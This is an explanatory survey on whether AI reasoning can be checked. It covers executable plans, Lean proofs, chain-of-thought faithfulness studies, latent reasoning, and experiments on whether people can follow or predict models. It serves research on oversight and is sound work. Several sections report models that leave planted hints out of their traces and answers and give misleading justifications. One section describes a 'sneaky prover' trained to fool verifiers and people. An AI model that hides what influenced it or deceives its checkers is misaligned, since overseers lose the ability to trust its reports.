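Many different pictures fit the same plan, so a plan doesn't determine a picture the way `12 / 3 * 2` determines 8. VisProg comes closest to determining the picture when it edits photographs. To replace a car, its program divides the image into objects, selects the car and has Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill in that region. The program therefore controls where the photograph changes but not what the new car looks like. Gupta and Kembhavi judged 59.8% of 107 edits correct. After using the displayed steps to reword some of the instructions, they judged 66.4% correct.

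*LayoutGPT* (2023) has a language model plan a new picture. The model lists each object with the position and size of a box, in a notation borrowed from web design, and an image generator trained to accept such boxes draws the result. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023) also starts with captioned boxes, but steers an ordinary diffusion model without retraining it. The software generates each object in its own box, then combines the objects into one scene. For the prompt "three cats to the left of a dog", a reader can count the boxes before the generator draws anything.

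Both papers check the finished pictures with an object detector, which locates and counts the objects. On prompts about numbers, positions, attributes and things to leave out, *LLM-grounded Diffusion* roughly doubled the accuracy of the diffusion model it was built on. *LayoutGPT* scored layouts and pictures separately, and the pictures were correct much less often than the layouts, so the image generator must have failed to follow some of the correct layouts.

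These scores compare the picture with the prompt, not with the plan. If the prompt asks for three cats but the plan contains only two, a generator that ignores the plan may still draw three and score well. A direct test compares the planned boxes with the boxes a detector finds in the picture. The developers of GLIGEN, the generator behind LayoutGPT's pictures, tested it this way. Moving a box and checking whether the object moves with it would also show whether the plan affects the picture.

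More recent systems write reasoning as well as boxes. *GoT* (2025) trains a model to describe the scene in sentences that include the objects' coordinates, and passes this text to a diffusion model. Users can edit the description or the coordinates before the diffusion model generates the image. *T2I-R1* (2025) uses one model to write a plan in words and then generate the image as a sequence of tokens. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and report improvements of 13% and 19% on two benchmarks.

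T2I-R1's rewards depend on the picture's quality and its fit to the prompt, not on whether it matches the written plan. The model also still has the prompt in its input when it draws. A better picture is therefore weak evidence that the plan guided it, and the plan is less closely tied to the picture than a program is to its result. The same is true of the written plans that Lim and colleagues showed to participants, which a language model also carries out itself.

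### Proofs for a checker

Formal proof is the strictest form of executable reasoning, because a machine checks every step instead of just running it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so a reader can accept a proof of thousands of lines without reading it line by line.

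The reader still has to check that the formal statement, including any definitions it relies on, matches the intended meaning. Mistakes are possible even in the pens problem. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down unless the statement specifies a different type of number. For 13 pens, `13 / 3 * 2` comes to 8 in Lean's whole numbers, whereas Python gives about 8.67. Lean will therefore accept a valid proof that the expression equals 8, even though 8 is the wrong price for 13 pens.

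Contradictory assumptions can cause worse trouble. If a statement assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof of whichever one the author chose. Lean has checked the proof correctly, but the theorem applies to no number.

Such mistakes are common, even among specialists. In *ReForm* (2025), a study of translating mathematics into Lean, experts compared formal statements with the original problems. In the worse of the two standard collections they examined, 38.5% of the human-written statements failed to express the intended meaning. Lean can detect a statement that breaks its grammar, but it accepts a well-formed statement of a different problem. Some researchers use a language model to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but this relies on the kind of fallible judgement that the checker was supposed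 to replace.

A checked proof can also be hard to follow. Lean has commands that search for a proof automatically, so a single word may stand for hundreds of small steps. A reader may then know for certain that a statement is true without understanding why. The proof also doesn't show how the model found it, since the model may have tried many approaches and kept only the one that passed.

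## Written reasoning and whether the answer depends on it

An interpreter receives only the program, but a language model that reasons in ordinary sentences still has the question in its input when it answers. Its answer may therefore depend on every line of the reasoning or on none of it, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

### How text carries a calculation

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use the results of lower layers, for the current token and earlier ones, but not those of higher layers. A model with 32 layers can therefore perform at most 32 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token. Writing out reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model produces is fed back into the first layer. After 100 tokens of reasoning, the computation behind the next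 token can run through 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers in sequence.

In the pens problem, a model might work out that there are four groups only in its last few layers, with too few left to multiply by 2. Once it has written "four", the word becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers for the multiplication. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the written text to working memory and conclude that a model has to use it for any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps.

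However, each written token carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys less than 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. When the model computes later tokens, it can also directly use the intermediate results behind earlier ones. The text is therefore only one of the links between steps, and part of the computation can be missing from it.

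### Prompted traces, trained traces and summaries

In 2022 researchers found that chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", helps language models solve more problems. Korbak and colleagues point out that reasoning produced this way is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

Reasoning models, which became widespread after 2024, learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the traces that led to correct answers more likely. In its basic form, this method rewards only the answer, so it doesn't directly push the trace to sound convincing or require it to be readable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek found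 reinforcement learning alone gave disorganised traces that mixed languages. Developers now usually train a model on example solutions before reinforcement learning. The same survey cites evidence that reasoning models make no more use of their layers per token than the models they started from, so their improvement seems to come from the longer text.

Many chat products show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. A summary can leave out a sentence that would have revealed a problem, so a faithful trace doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. The final answer can leave out even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in questions and searched the responses of 12 open-weight reasoning models for words related to the hints. They appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures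 were 93% and 0%. Anyone who read only the final answers would have missed most of these mentions, although a keyword doesn't prove that the model relied on the hint.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint influenced it and check whether the trace acknowledges this:

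score = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that the models often followed the pattern and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

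In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the influenced answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young adapted the six kinds for 498 questions, with every hint pointing to a wrong answer. Five of them are pieces of text, and these changed 10,276 answers. One judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. A second method searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models, and it found one in 82.6%. These are the percentages for seven of the 12 models:

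| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high as in the earlier study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge affects the measured rate. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, the second-lowest rate for any kind of hint, while the keyword method found one in 97.3%, the highest. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the keyword method needed only a matching phrase. Young did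 not have people label any of the traces, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Some differences are too large for the choice of judge alone to explain. Seed-1.6-Flash came last by either method. With Claude as the judge, models acknowledged hints presented as stolen from the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

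### Omission and unfaithfulness

A low score on the hint test shows that traces leave out a cause the researchers planted, but what the traces do contain may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many such traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can report everything a network computed.

Their own hint test, on three small models, classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the models had been using text that the hint test marked as unfaithful. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36%, so they repeated the analysis on traces that contained none of the hint's words and got the same result.

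They also generated many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 traces. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, so the result is weaker support than it seems. A user normally reads a single trace, so the 13% is the relevant figure for them. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, generating more traces hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning it at least once.

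A more informative experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace the model writes for it. Adding a hint gives the question *x*ₕ, for which the model writes the trace *c*ₕ. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the original trace is replaced with the one the model wrote under the hint's influence. For example, if the probability is 0.10 with the original trace and no hint, 0.30 with the original trace and the hint, and 0.45 with the new trace and no hint, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

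When the hint was the professor's opinion, all the small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The traces passed on the hint's influence by arguing for the hinted option. With the metadata hint, which states the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. A trace can therefore help produce an answer without showing why the model argued for it. A reader might find a flaw in the argument but could not tell from the trace whether the professor's opinion mattered.

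### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Other experiments change the trace and leave the question alone. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed four of them with a model of 175 billion parameters:

- **Cutting.** They stopped the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer. If a model shown only "Twelve pens make four groups of three" already answers 8, it didn't need the later sentences.
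- **Adding a mistake.** They altered one sentence and let the model write the rest again. One problem involved 24% of a group that made up 30% of a population. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.
- **Filler.** They replaced the trace with dots, to see whether the model only needed more tokens to compute with. Accuracy didn't improve on answering without a trace.
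- **Rewording.** They paraphrased the trace, to see whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same.

The results of the cutting test varied widely by task. The last column of this table measures how often cutting the trace changed the answer, and 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers made the cut.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Effect of cutting |
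|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On the algebra problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the science questions, the model almost always gave the answer it would have given without the trace, so the trace worked like an after-the-fact explanation even though the model wrote it before answering. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on their traces, probably because they could solve more of the problem without writing out steps.

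If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, that is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. For example, if someone changes "four groups" to "five groups" and the model still answers 8, it may not have used the text, or it may have used it and corrected the mistake. Even when the answer depends on the text, the text may not fully explain it, as the experiments with the professor showed.

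### Resampling single sentences

Lanham and colleagues' traces averaged four sentences. The traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 because they came from a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In a trace that long, some sentences may determine the answer while many others don't affect it.

The cutting test can mislead here. If a crucial calculation always comes near the end, a model that has to answer before reaching it will usually be wrong. Every earlier sentence then looks unimportant, including the one that led the model to do the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue to the end, 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they keep the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. The importance of the sentence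 is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance = Σₐ *p*′(*a*) · log(*p*′(*a*) / *p*(*a*)),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* with the sentence and *p*′(*a*) the share without it. For instance, if 80% of continuations reach 8 with the sentence and 40% without it, and the rest all reach 10, the importance is about 0.38. If the shares are equal, it is 0.

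When the researchers forced the model to answer early, sentences that performed calculations appeared most important. When they used resampling instead, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or reconsidered something. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A model that has settled on multiplying 5 by 4 will do the multiplication correctly, so getting the right answer depends on whether it reconsiders that plan.

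Hu and colleagues cite other work in which such second thoughts mostly confirmed an answer and rarely changed it. The choice of problems may explain the difference. Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored the rest of a trace once the answer had settled. Their findings come from only 20 traces. The method also takes a lot of computation, since resampling every sentence of an average trace would require about 14,400 continuations.

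*Thought Branches* (2025) found that when a thought is removed, reasoning models often write it again a few sentences later, so the answer stays the same even if the thought was essential. Its stricter measure counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. Resampling is the best available way to find out which parts of a trace steer the rest, but it doesn't examine the network's internals, so it can't reveal considerations that the model never wrote down.

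### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues require the steps of a faithful trace to be sound reasoning, to determine the answer at least in part, and to include everything relevant that influenced it. They argue that current traces often fail all three conditions and that many researchers overlook this. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

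Apart from the hint tests, much of their evidence consists of traces whose steps don't fit the conclusions reached. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" with no mention of the change, so the written 16 can't have produced the answer. Other models reached correct answers to competition problems through steps that made no sense. They also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition, which described carrying the 1.

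Their first condition is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness. A trace that accurately records a mistake would fail it, even though a reader could see from the trace exactly what went wrong. The dispute is mainly about the other two conditions, especially whether an explanation must disclose everything.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning takes place in its hidden states. It cites findings that these states indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing, so software can stop the trace early with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the last part of a long trace is often unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about the earlier part, because the model had already written that part and could use it.

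### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. It may do so out of habit, which can fail at any time, or because it can't do the task otherwise. In the second case, the architecture forces some of the reasoning into the text. They add that people can normally understand this text because models learn to write from human language, though nothing guarantees that they will.

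The evaluation group METR tested this claim in August 2025 on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and described the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model consistently failed to solve and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy one states the answer, while a harder one gives it as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also asked the model to solve each clue without any reasoning, and classed a clue as requiring a reasoning trace if the model answered correctly at most 1% of the time.

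METR examined 21,272 traces involving such clues and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. The clues METR took from Anthropic's earlier tests were much easier, and every model could solve them at least 99% of the time without writing anything. The low scores on those tests therefore come from cases where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning.

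METR's standard for faithfulness is relaxed. For a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", it accepts a trace in which the model claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The trace includes all the arithmetic, but the model misstates where it came from. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to admit using the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clue was complex. The researchers also had to use what they call a "rather unnatural prompt" to make the models use the clues consistently, and this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

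The two sides are therefore mostly right about different things. The trace very probably contains the calculation when a problem needs a long one, but it may omit an influence that can sway the model without calculation, such as a professor's opinion or a familiar pattern of letters. This seriously limits the trace's use for checking whether a model was biased, because a bias seldom needs any calculation to affect the answer.

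Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more within a single pass through their layers, and Lanham and colleagues' results for larger models are consistent with this. METR tested models from 2025, so some of its hard clues may be easy for the strongest models of late 2026. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding traces for looking good or being short could make them less faithful.

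Some researchers now directly compare the written reasoning with the model's hidden states. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put the model's internal computation at each token of a trace into words, layer by layer, and train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method also works on other datasets and models. But such a classifier learns from examples, so it depends on another test to label the unfaithful traces correctly.

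### Reasoning in hidden states

Other research removes the readable step. Normally a model picks a token from its last hidden state *h*, discards the rest of *h* and feeds the token's embedding back in as the next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as a collapse that every written step must go through. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the choice of a token and feeds *h* itself back in. The model can repeat this several times before it returns to ordinary text.

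Training begins with written solutions and removes them in stages. With the pens problem, the model would first learn the full three-sentence trace. In the next stage, one or more hidden states would replace "Twelve pens make four groups of three", and later stages would replace the other sentences too. The loss counts only the remaining text, so nothing requires a hidden state to represent the sentence it replaced.

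Hao and colleagues found that Coconut outperformed written reasoning on ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model must find a route through a network of statements such as "every X is a Y". They argue that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel, whereas a written sentence commits it to one.

Researchers have since developed many variants. CODI trains a model's hidden states to reproduce what a model with written reasoning computes at certain steps. SoftThinking, a comparison method in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds a blend of several likely tokens' embeddings back into the model. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) keeps separate tokens but replaces words with abstract ones. It also describes hybrids that alternate hidden states with text so that the reasoning stays partly readable. Most published analyses use small models.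 For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and CODI on models of up to four billion parameters.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether the hidden steps do what their developers believe. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and then removed the hidden steps when testing them. One control used fixed placeholder tokens, which the model learns during training, and never fed a hidden state back in. These are the percentages of correct answers:

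| Method | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | School mathematics | School mathematics, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | not tested | 41.9 | not tested |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the puzzles, where Hao and colleagues had seen signs of a search, Coconut did just as well without its hidden steps. The control without feedback did almost as well and showed the same signs of a search. Coconut's advantage there probably comes more from the staged training than from anything the hidden steps compute. On school mathematics, the hidden steps clearly mattered but gave no advantage over written reasoning.

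Software can still convert a hidden step into the token it most resembles, and that token often matches a number from the written solution. Aswal and colleagues found such matches more often in the placeholder model than in CODI, although CODI solved many more of the mathematics problems. So finding a readable number inside the network is no better evidence that the model used it to reach the answer than finding a readable sentence in a trace.

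## Whether people can follow the reasoning and predict the model

A person who reads the trace for the 12 pens may find every sentence clear. They may also know which sentences led the model to 8, or be able to predict its answer for 13 pens. People tend to call all three "understanding". Researchers have measured them separately, and the results give little support for the common assumption that the first is a sign of the others.

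### Traces that help models but not readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces that models learn most from with the traces that people find readable. Their questions give a few facts about a person and ask which of them held at the same time. They trained four small language models further on these questions, each time with one of four kinds of trace:

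- the original traces of DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- after-the-fact explanations based on those traces
- short, correct traces that a program had put together from the relevant facts

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries and explanations. The researchers also recruited 100 people in groups of 25. Each group read five examples of one kind of trace and rated them from 1 to 5.

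| What people rated | DeepSeek-R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, yet people rated these traces worst. The program's traces got the best ratings but were among the least useful for training. Length may explain much of the difference in ratings, since DeepSeek-R1 tends to write far more than a 100-word summary. Nobody tested whether the participants understood the traces, so the ratings measure only their impressions.

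That impression can be misleading. Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, and the program's traces again scored highest, at 4.86. The instructions described each trace as an explanation of how the model got its answer, but no model had written the ones that participants rated highest.

### Traces for the wrong maze

A trace can help a model even if its content has nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

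*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of the log gives a square with its *g* and *h*, so software can check whether a trace is a valid search of the maze.

For a second set of training examples, the researchers kept each maze and its correct route but replaced the log with that of a different maze. They did this for two kinds of maze and trained separate models on each kind. These are the percentages of new mazes of the same kind that the models solved:

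| Training examples | Corridor mazes | Grids with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0 | not reported |
| Route and the maze's own log | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Route and another maze's log | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on mismatched logs did better than those trained on correct ones, although none of their correct routes came with a valid trace. Someone reading one of these traces would be following a search through a different maze. When the researchers replaced only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the replaced share grew. They suggest that consistent form matters more for the model's performance than correct content.

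On the grids with random walls, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one of the models trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of its correct routes that came with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of a trace was also an unreliable clue to a problem's difficulty, though readers may assume that a model writes more when a problem is harder. The model trained on corridor mazes did write more for harder mazes of the same kind, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of its trace and the length of the true search. On grids with random walls, which it had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.02.

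These models learned from artificial logs, and their results don't show that the content of every trace is irrelevant. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from traces, and accuracy hardly changed. It concludes that traces mainly serve to store intermediate results. For the pens, a model might need the 4 and the 8 but not "Each group costs 2 euros". If so, a reader can still learn something from the numbers, but the model needs the connecting words least, and those words make the text easy to follow.

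### Training models to be readable

Some developers reward readability as well as correct answers during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for keeping the trace in one language. The developers tested it on a seven-billion-parameter model that tended to mix languages. The reward kept the language consistent; without it, mixing got worse during training. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable output. The reward only addresses language mixing, so a trace entirely in English can still ramble or contain mistakes.

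In an earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that people could easily check, a property they call legibility. Training a model only for correctness had made its solutions harder for people to judge. The researchers therefore set up a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, which scores from 0 to 1 how likely a solution is to be correct.

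The prover plays one of two roles. As a helpful prover it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover it should write wrong solutions that convince it. The reward follows two rules:

1. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not.
2. Among solutions that fit the role, the one with the higher verifier score earns more.

Suppose the helpful prover gives the correct answer to the pens problem, 8. It gets a higher reward if the verifier scores its solution 0.9 than if the verifier scores it 0.4, but either reward is higher than it would get for answering 10. The sneaky prover gets a higher reward for being convincing only when its answer is wrong, such as 10. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then train the prover against the new verifier. Ideally, the final verifier accepts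 all the helpful prover's solutions and rejects all the wrong ones.

The researchers also had people judge solutions under a time limit. As the models trained, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So solutions that are easier for a small model to check are also easier for people to check, but the same training produces a model that is better at fooling people. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

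Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution doesn't necessarily show how the prover reasoned, so this kind of training may help people judge answers without helping them learn anything about the model.

### Knowing which steps mattered

A reader who wants to know how a model got its answer has to work out which earlier steps produced the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 easy school mathematics problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. The model always used its most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a change.

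Eighty participants, all with a university degree, each answered 50 questions of this kind. For each question, they saw the trace up to the target and four marked sentences, one of which was a cause. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without the causal sentence. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

Participants scored 29.0% on average, with individual scores ranging from 12% to 48%. Technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

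The average combines very different results for the models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. The Qwen3 result suggests that people's sense of which steps follow from which led them away from the right answer.

One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts by looking for something else. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but deleting that sentence changes nothing, presumably because the model can still read the figure in the problem.

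The test is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It measures whether people can identify what makes the model write a particular sentence next, not what makes it reach a particular answer. Both models solved all of these problems, and the answer to the one about James is 540 metres a week whether or not the model first writes that it will break the problem down. A reader could follow all the arithmetic and still fail the test. The low scores do show that people can't reconstruct a model's process by reading its text as they would read a person's explanation.

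*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning text, which is what a reader takes the words to mean, from the reasoning tokens, which are the same words serving as stored results that the model carries from one round of computation to the next. "Hmm, let me break this down" means almost nothing to a reader, but as part of the model's input it can change what the model writes next.

### Predicting the model's next answer

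Simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs, is a more practical test, because the prediction is either right or wrong. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), participants read a model's answer and explanation, then inferred its answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say the same of penguins. The main measure is

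precision = correct predictions / all predictions,

which leaves out any question that the explanation doesn't help to answer.

On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, precision was 81.1% for reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before its answer and 83.9% for explanations it wrote afterwards. Writing the explanation first therefore didn't make it more useful for predicting the model's answers. In one failure, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

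Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logical. People agreed with one another fairly well (0.39), but plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), so explanations that people found convincing were no more likely to lead them to correct predictions than ones they found weak.

Precision has a drawback as a measure, because a reader might have predicted the same answers without any explanation. Later studies therefore compare predictions with and without one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

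normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled people.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made this comparison with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, with or without GPT-4's explanation. The follow-ups changed the original question in seven ways. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

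| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker quantity word ("some" for "all") | 82 | 84 |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| Supporting facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Background assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Overall, they got about 15 more answers right out of 700, a normalised gain of about 5%, which could easily be chance.

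The participants' written reasons suggest that people did well when an explanation stated a rule that was also needed to answer the follow-up question, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

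Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These gains differ too much from people's to serve as estimates of them, even allowing for the fact that the averages cover explanations from three models and the human study used only GPT-4's. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

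This matters because the largest studies of newer models use AI predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a pair might describe two patients who differ in one or two details, and the model would decide whether each has heart disease. The models' explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

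Most of this gain doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the model itself. Replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the normalised gain only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Any sensible argument for an answer gives a predictor some idea of which details matter. The small drop is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

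Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men ahead and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle was clear, but a reader who believed it would have predicted that the model would let the car continue again.

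### Predicting from named features

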